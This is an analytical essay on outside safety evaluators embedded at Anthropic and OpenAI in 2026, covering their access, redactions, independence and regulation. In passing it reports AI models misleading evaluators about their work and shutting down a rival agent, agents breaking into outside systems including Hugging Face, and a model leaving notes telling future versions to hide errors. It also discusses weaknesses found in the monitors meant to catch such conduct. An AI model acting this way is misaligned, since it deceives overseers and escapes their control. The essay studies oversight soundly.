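### Amodei's pledge

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei urged AI companies to slow down how fast they make their models more capable. The first step he proposed was to embed outside evaluators in the companies. SE Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge and then attacks it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Each leading developer would give a team from an organisation such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training methods as well as finished models.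 Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI later promised something similar.

Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. A company that slows down falls behind if its competitors only pretend to, and competitors can't see each other's training runs. Public releases reveal little because a company can keep its best model for its own use. An evaluator inside the company could report whether it was keeping its promise.

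In June, according to The Decoder, Amodei had asked governments to require qualified third parties to test for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model, much as the American aviation authority can ground unsafe aircraft. The September pledge gave evaluators access to the company but no power to stop a release.

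### What METR received

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Its six members have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This could matter as much as access to the systems, because employees may be able to explain why a test was dropped when the files record only that it was.

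The evaluators still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them. The fear of leaks has some basis, since METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

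METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing, which Reuters describes.

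| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator may publicly challenge |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. It makes sense to check that an evaluator can keep information confidential before sharing more, but an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier also has a reason to go easy on the company in its first review.

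Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners permanently inside it to catch dangerous decisions early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank's examiners work for a public authority, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement.

### Negotiations over what evaluators may publish

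A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. The negotiations must have been nearly over by then, so METR's proposal and the press coverage may not have changed the outcome.

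The disagreement is hard to avoid because evidence of a risk can also be a trade secret. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method makes a model much better at its work but also better at hiding mistakes. She can either convince readers by describing the method, which competitors would like to know, or leave it out and ask readers to trust her.

METR's reviews in October and November came out under two older sets of terms.

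| | October review | November reports | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | The internal version of Anthropic's risk report | A private version of the report, internal data, interviews with staff | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk staff see them |
| What Anthropic could remove | Any part, or the whole review | Any information that was not already public | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance |

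Anthropic could have stopped publication of the October review, but it removed nothing. In November, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The October reviewers had seen much less that Anthropic would want to withhold, so the greater access in November led to more redaction. The new terms are stricter as written, but Anthropic considers information about training and computing power commercially sensitive, and the public doesn't yet know how much of it the terms' narrow categories cover.

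### The October review of misalignment

Anthropic published the report under review, its *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August. The report covers Mythos 5, Anthropic's latest leading model at the time, and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent.

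Anthropic argues that the risk is still low. It thinks it very unlikely that a severe fault runs through all of a model's behaviour without anyone having noticed. If there were such a fault, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. In the report, Anthropic also acknowledges weaknesses in this argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

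Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new access. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi says METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. The reviewers made small changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments, but did not change their conclusions.

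The invoice agent shows what such a review can catch. Suppose the company estimates a 5% chance that its agent has a hidden tendency to divert money, and a 10% chance that its monitoring would miss the theft. It multiplies the two and reports a risk of 0.5%. A reviewer who has only the report can object that an agent able to hide the tendency during testing would probably also be good at evading the monitoring. If the chance of missing the theft is actually 60%, the risk is 3%, six times as high. But she couldn't learn from the report that someone had switched the monitoring off for two weeks in March. An embedded evaluator might find that in the logs or hear about it from an engineer.

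### The November reports on automated research

METR and Anthropic also disagreed about how much AI was speeding up AI research. A large speedup could lead to more dangerous models before anyone has prepared safeguards for them.

In May, METR (2026) had said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used a model, but METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown that people judge such things badly. The report also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

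For the next round, Anthropic gave METR much more access. From mid-August to late October, it shared internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview researchers. On 5 November, Anthropic published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR believed that most of the acceleration came from AI, and was confident that it was not caused by faster growth in the computing power used for training.

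Users of Anthropic's best internal model also told METR or their colleagues that, on average, they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's messaging system, so METR's objections to the February survey also apply to it. It is also far larger than the increase in measured progress. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

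The test scores are better evidence, and METR could not have collected all of them from outside. The unreleased models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, applies these findings to the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which should be reached while the risk is still low. It looked to Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who read her colleagues' findings, as though Anthropic had already reached a different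 threshold, the "dramatic acceleration" described in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling severe risks.

Readers can check only part of this. For example, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but according to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine them.

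Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what had sped up the research would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for keeping methods secret. But a company that simply wanted to stay ahead could use the same argument, and outsiders can't tell which redactions served which purpose.

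McCandlish also said the work began well before the embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from them. So neither the October review nor the November reports tested the new arrangement. The November reports are still evidence of what METR can learn when it sees more than a finished document.

### What changed as a result

METR's reviews of the August report came too late to affect the models they covered, so they could only influence later decisions. The R&D review assessed models that existed on 15 July, and by the time METR published it, Anthropic had finished training two more. In his reply, McCandlish promised a report on how well Anthropic was meeting its own policy, along with new measures to strengthen safety and security, but he didn't name a decision that the company had already changed.

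Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research in the August report, three months after METR criticised the February report. METR may have influenced the change, but the timing doesn't prove it.

Preparing material for METR had a clearer effect. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these cases. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

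Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic's staff, not METR, had discovered the fourth incident, and they found it because they had to give METR a complete set of records.

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This was closer to a penetration test than to a review of a report. It gave Anthropic's engineers specific weaknesses to fix in a system they could still change, whereas when a risk rating is disputed, management has to decide what, if anything, to do.

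### Can six people examine a company?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people with employee-level access will also receive as many documents as an employee does, and will spend most of their time keeping up with them. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell still prefers six evaluators to none, but would treat their findings as those of a pilot project.

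The number of transcripts supports his point. If each of the six read 100 transcripts a day for 250 working days, together they would cover 150,000 in a year, about 0.03% of the 481 million that Anthropic searched. They could use a random sample to estimate how often common problems occur. A fault that appears in one transcript in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 3,000 (1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95). But they would almost certainly have missed all four break-ins by sampling. To find such rare events, they need automated searches, and if they use Claude for these, they are relying on the product they are supposed to examine.

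Instead of reading everything, the six can concentrate on a few important claims, such as whether the monitoring covers every internal agent, and ask the engineers who run it. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, welcomed the arrangement as exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Both men may be right, because six well-informed people can check whether particular statements by the company are true, but their silence about a subject doesn't mean they looked at it. METR could reduce this misunderstanding by listing what it did not examine.

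Gyges argues that however many people METR sends, it has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take back, and he thinks the proposal looks like an attempt to evade real oversight. He wrote in September, before Anthropic published the terms, but his point about authority still stands, since METR can't stop a release or prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement. His suspicion about the motive is harder to reconcile with what happened in November, when Anthropic let METR report that the company might have missed its own warning threshold, shortly before a planned public share sale that could have been the largest ever. If Anthropic had wanted only the appearance of oversight, it would probably have chosen a less outspoken evaluator.

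### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. The first evaluator it named was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to test Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. Accenture is also a business partner of Anthropic, and Anthropic pays it.

Accenture is so large that a fee from one client is unlikely to make it dependent on that client. But the people at Faculty who do the tests may feel dependent on Anthropic if it is one of their more important customers, and a damaging report could also hurt the wider partnership. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but those accountants must follow legal rules on independence. Faculty can still do useful technical tests under these conditions, especially if it finds concrete flaws that Anthropic's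 engineers can reproduce, but its assurance that a model is safe should carry less weight.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It could therefore withstand losing Anthropic's goodwill more easily than a small consultancy might.

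METR still needs the companies' unreleased models, as it has acknowledged. Its *Featured Research* states that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (units of text that a model processes). With $71 million, METR could buy the tokens, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model. This is arguably the operational dependence that Anthropic's standard warns against, and any evaluator of unreleased models would share it. Experts also told Reuters they were concerned about companies choosing their own reviewers. Even an evaluator that refuses a fee knows that the company can choose someone else next time.

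### Working beside the people under review

An evaluator who shares an office with Anthropic's staff may gradually start to think like them, and her reports can become milder without anyone pressuring her. She hears the reasons for every compromise from people she likes, and many of those reasons are good. She also needs these people to keep giving her information.

Some of METR's staff had close ties to employees of AI companies before METR got employee-level access at Anthropic. Gyges notes that METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

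METR criticised Anthropic in May and November despite these ties. However, the reports came from work separate from the embedded team's, so they provide little evidence of how a year in the same office will affect the six.

One of Anthropic's security rules may make the problem worse by keeping METR's embedded team apart from the rest of METR. Even colleagues on other projects with Anthropic can't see the team's material. The rule protects secrets, but it prevents the people best placed to notice a change in the team's judgement from checking its conclusions against the evidence. METR could replace some of the team's six members each year, as bank regulators do, though every newcomer would need months to learn how Anthropic works. It could also ask Anthropic to let one senior METR colleague who has never worked in Anthropic's offices see the evidence and challenge each report before publication.

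## Outside evaluators on narrower terms: four assessors at OpenAI

METR's team at Anthropic has broad access and no single assignment. OpenAI also let outside evaluators into its offices in 2026, but their visits were shorter and covered subjects agreed in advance. Some of the first evaluators came to investigate an incident.

### Six days on the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026, the company let three outsiders investigate: two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave. According to Mother Jones, they had only two days on site at first. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

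The investigators reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. To read everything in the six days, each of the three researchers would have had to get through almost 3,900 messages and files a day, or one every seven seconds of an eight-hour day.

They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged in their report that the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher from Redwood, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often left out key details. He also said there were no good methods yet for understanding what many agents are trying to do when they work together.

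These weaknesses matter less for message counts, which a program can produce reliably, than for the investigators' conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test would score them. That conclusion depended on interpreting what the agents had written, which the analysis tools did badly. More days on site would have let the researchers check more of the tools' work by hand.

With so little time, the assessors also needed help from employees who knew where to look. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was their technical point of contact. OpenAI dismissed him a few months later.

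### What evaluators could publish before November

Until the summer, OpenAI had a lot of control over what evaluators published. In June, METR tested the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risks, but its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

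From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood tried a closer arrangement with OpenAI. Each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found weaknesses in the safeguards OpenAI relies on. OpenAI says it has since fixed them, but the two groups have not checked the fixes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could read internal code and documents and question some of the technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

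OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. METR and Redwood had agreed to this in advance. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. It makes sense to keep the details of a monitoring system from people who might want to evade it, but readers who don't know whether a company has cut anything can't tell how far to trust the rest. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

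### Altman's pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators with a similar promise. He said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Software companies get this time under coordinated disclosure. At the end of September, OpenAI also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and six technology companies.

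The Accord is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge. An outsider can make an independent assessment by spending a month checking one safety control, without anything like an employee's access. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessors in November, it said they supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi points out that OpenAI did not mention the pledge.

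### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. Apollo Research and METR had evaluated OpenAI's models before. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
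|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and correcting models during training |
| Extent | Six people for four months | One training run, with a second assessment still under discussion | Six weeks from early December | Researchers working with OpenAI's staff |
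| Main material | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | The internal calculations of models |
| Publication | Two reports, after redaction | Findings, after redaction | One report, after redaction, with nothing on internal-only models | Lessons from the work as it progresses |

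Apollo is looking for what it calls subversion, in which a model tries to weaken the checks on itself or on later models. The concern has some basis in experience, since OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

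Apollo plans to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. To check the first, Apollo can look at which behaviour training rewarded. To check the third, it needs records of what models did inside the company, where they might behave differently than in tests.

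OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because the material could make the company look bad. This promise is useful, but Apollo will find it hard to enforce because it can't judge whether a document contains a trade secret without reading it.

METR's first assessment covers a single run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. It may find failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But if METR found no failures, readers would still learn little about OpenAI's other models.

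In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at a developer. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR had also said that outsiders who experiment on unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on the scope of the broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

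Transluce published the most detailed terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited reasoning. They can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

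OpenAI has to approve the Transluce staff who work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and desks. The two organizations intend to do a follow-up assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect decisions to release models. Examining those decisions would be especially useful after OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o.

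Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve models during training, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, since its researchers join while engineers can still change them. But because it helps build the models, it is not in a good position to tell the public whether they are safe.

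### Redactions and unreleased models

The November terms let evaluators say more than the summer pilot did about what is withheld from readers. Apollo and Transluce can both explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes this right as essential to the pilot. But Transluce's agreement allows OpenAI to request the removal of any non-public information, rather than only the narrow categories Anthropic uses.

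Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. Suppose it finds that one of OpenAI's tests catches nine out of ten lies told by a released model but only half the lies told by a newer, unreleased one. The public report could include only the first result, so readers would think the test worked well. They would miss the more important finding that it was getting worse as the models improved.

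The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions to the committee. Unlike the testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o, the committee can delay a release. Zico Kolter, its chair, has said that it formally asked for a delay twice, that its questions led to delays on other occasions, and that nobody at the company resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes his account but complains that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. It also sees signs that the nonprofit may not be supervising the company as independently as it should.

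So Transluce might influence a release through a finding it isn't allowed to publish. This could do more for the safety of a particular model than a public report would. But if the committee ignored the finding, outsiders would probably never know.

### Talking to OpenAI's employees

The agreements are most restrictive about conversations with staff. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

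Apollo also can't publish a claim based only on an employee's word. It needs either its own evidence or a formal confirmation from OpenAI, which OpenAI calls an attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If the logs are outside its agreed access and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

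The attestation rule sensibly keeps employees' mistakes and casual remarks from being published as findings without a check. Requiring evidence would be enough for that, but the rule goes further when OpenAI controls both the confirmation and the records that could replace it.

The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend. An employee who thinks her managers are hiding a fault has good reason to keep them from knowing she is speaking to an evaluator. If Apollo has to involve OpenAI first, the company will presumably find out who approached Apollo. She may then say nothing, and Apollo will never learn of her concern.

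### Was the pledge met?

"Employee-like access" is vague. Most employees of a large company can't open every file, and a new engineer on OpenAI's payments team probably knows less about its training runs than Apollo will. OpenAI could correctly argue that its assessors will see some of the same code, data and models as its own researchers.

Employees can usually ask a colleague in another team what is going on, and they notice things nobody asked them to look for. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Since Transluce chose to take part and hopes for a larger project next year, it had little reason to understate the access it was getting.

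Zvi welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI picked credible partners. His main objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. An assessor can do excellent work on the question in her contract and still miss the most serious problem in the company. For example, the company selling the invoice agent might ask an outsider to test whether the agent recognises forged invoices. She might correctly report that it does without learning that a sales manager has removed the payment ceiling for an important customer, against company policy. An evaluator with free access to the office might hear about the change in her first week.

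Mother Jones adds that OpenAI gives each assessor different terms and makes the final decision on much of what they investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the announcements by Apollo and Transluce support most of its description.

OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official confirmation of things they learned informally. It also says its procedures balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Confidentiality is a real concern with METR, which works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

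An agreed scope also has practical advantages. A team with a precise question knows which records it needs, and readers know afterwards what the team examined. A narrow scope can also be a first step, as it is for SecureBio at Anthropic.

None of these reasons requires OpenAI to control which employees may speak to the assessors, and none explains why Altman promised something else in September. OpenAI could have said then that it would start with limited pilots. It still has to show that the pilots are only a beginning, and the follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 will be an early test.

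### Three dismissed researchers

In October, between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak. According to Zvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. Two of them link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators, but OpenAI's stated reason, as Zvi summarises it, was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

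The two accounts may overlap, since both concern dealings with outsiders. The disagreement is about whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or helped the evaluators in a way OpenAI should have welcomed. To judge that, people outside the company would need to know what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share, and neither is public.

All three later said that the November agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed the company, and nobody had a good answer. His account is first-hand and consistent with the published terms, though as a dismissed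 employee he may hold a grudge.

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. An engineer who isn't sure whether she may mention an old test result will probably keep it to herself. OpenAI could reduce this caution by giving staff written rules on what they may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows the rules in good faith.

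### Apollo's complaint

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about the scope of the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definite conclusion with such limited access.

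Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee replied that the part in question was the complete training run of a frontier model. Both descriptions could be accurate. The records of a full training run may be large enough to keep six people busy for months. But they bear mainly on the first of Apollo's four claims, that training did not reward subversion. They can't show what models did later, when employees used them for ordinary work.

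The dispute became public because Apollo had negotiated the right to discuss the limits on its work. Under the terms of the summer pilot, readers might have seen only a short summary that didn't mention the evaluators had wanted more. Publicity puts some pressure on OpenAI, but Apollo can't make the company hand over the records. Apollo can keep working with what it has or leave, and if it leaves, the public will learn even less.

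### Access without the company's consent

Apollo is in this position because it has only the rights OpenAI agreed to give it. The 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues, from the auditing institute AVERI, defines four AI Assurance Levels that can describe how much assessors can prove under such an arrangement. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

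For the invoice agent, an auditor near the bottom of the scale might spend a month checking payment records the company had selected. An auditor near the top would need records the company couldn't alter, perhaps sent directly from the customers' banks, and would keep receiving them after her first report. The November assessments look closer to the bottom because they are short and depend heavily on material OpenAI chooses to provide.

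A higher level gives more confidence in the result, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept an audit. Lawmakers could still use the levels to specify how thorough a compulsory audit has to be.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of AI developers from 2028. A legal duty changes the negotiation because the company can no longer refuse an audit. It may still have a good deal of influence if it picks and pays the auditor and decides which documents are relevant. Large companies likewise must have their accounts audited but choose their accountants.

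The European Union relies partly on a code of practice, which developers of general-purpose AI can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that could pose systemic risks, signatories agree to use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. Exceptions apply if, for instance, a new model is about as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has searched and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter because few organisations can do this work, and several of the best known are already busy at OpenAI and Anthropic.

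The code requires "appropriate" access, a term vague enough to allow the kind of argument Apollo and OpenAI are having. Apollo can't settle such an argument, but an EU regulator could, using its new powers. An evaluator's access is independent of the company's consent only if someone else decides what she needs to see and the company faces a penalty for refusing. She would also need protection from being replaced after a critical report, and employees who speak to her would need protection from dismissal.
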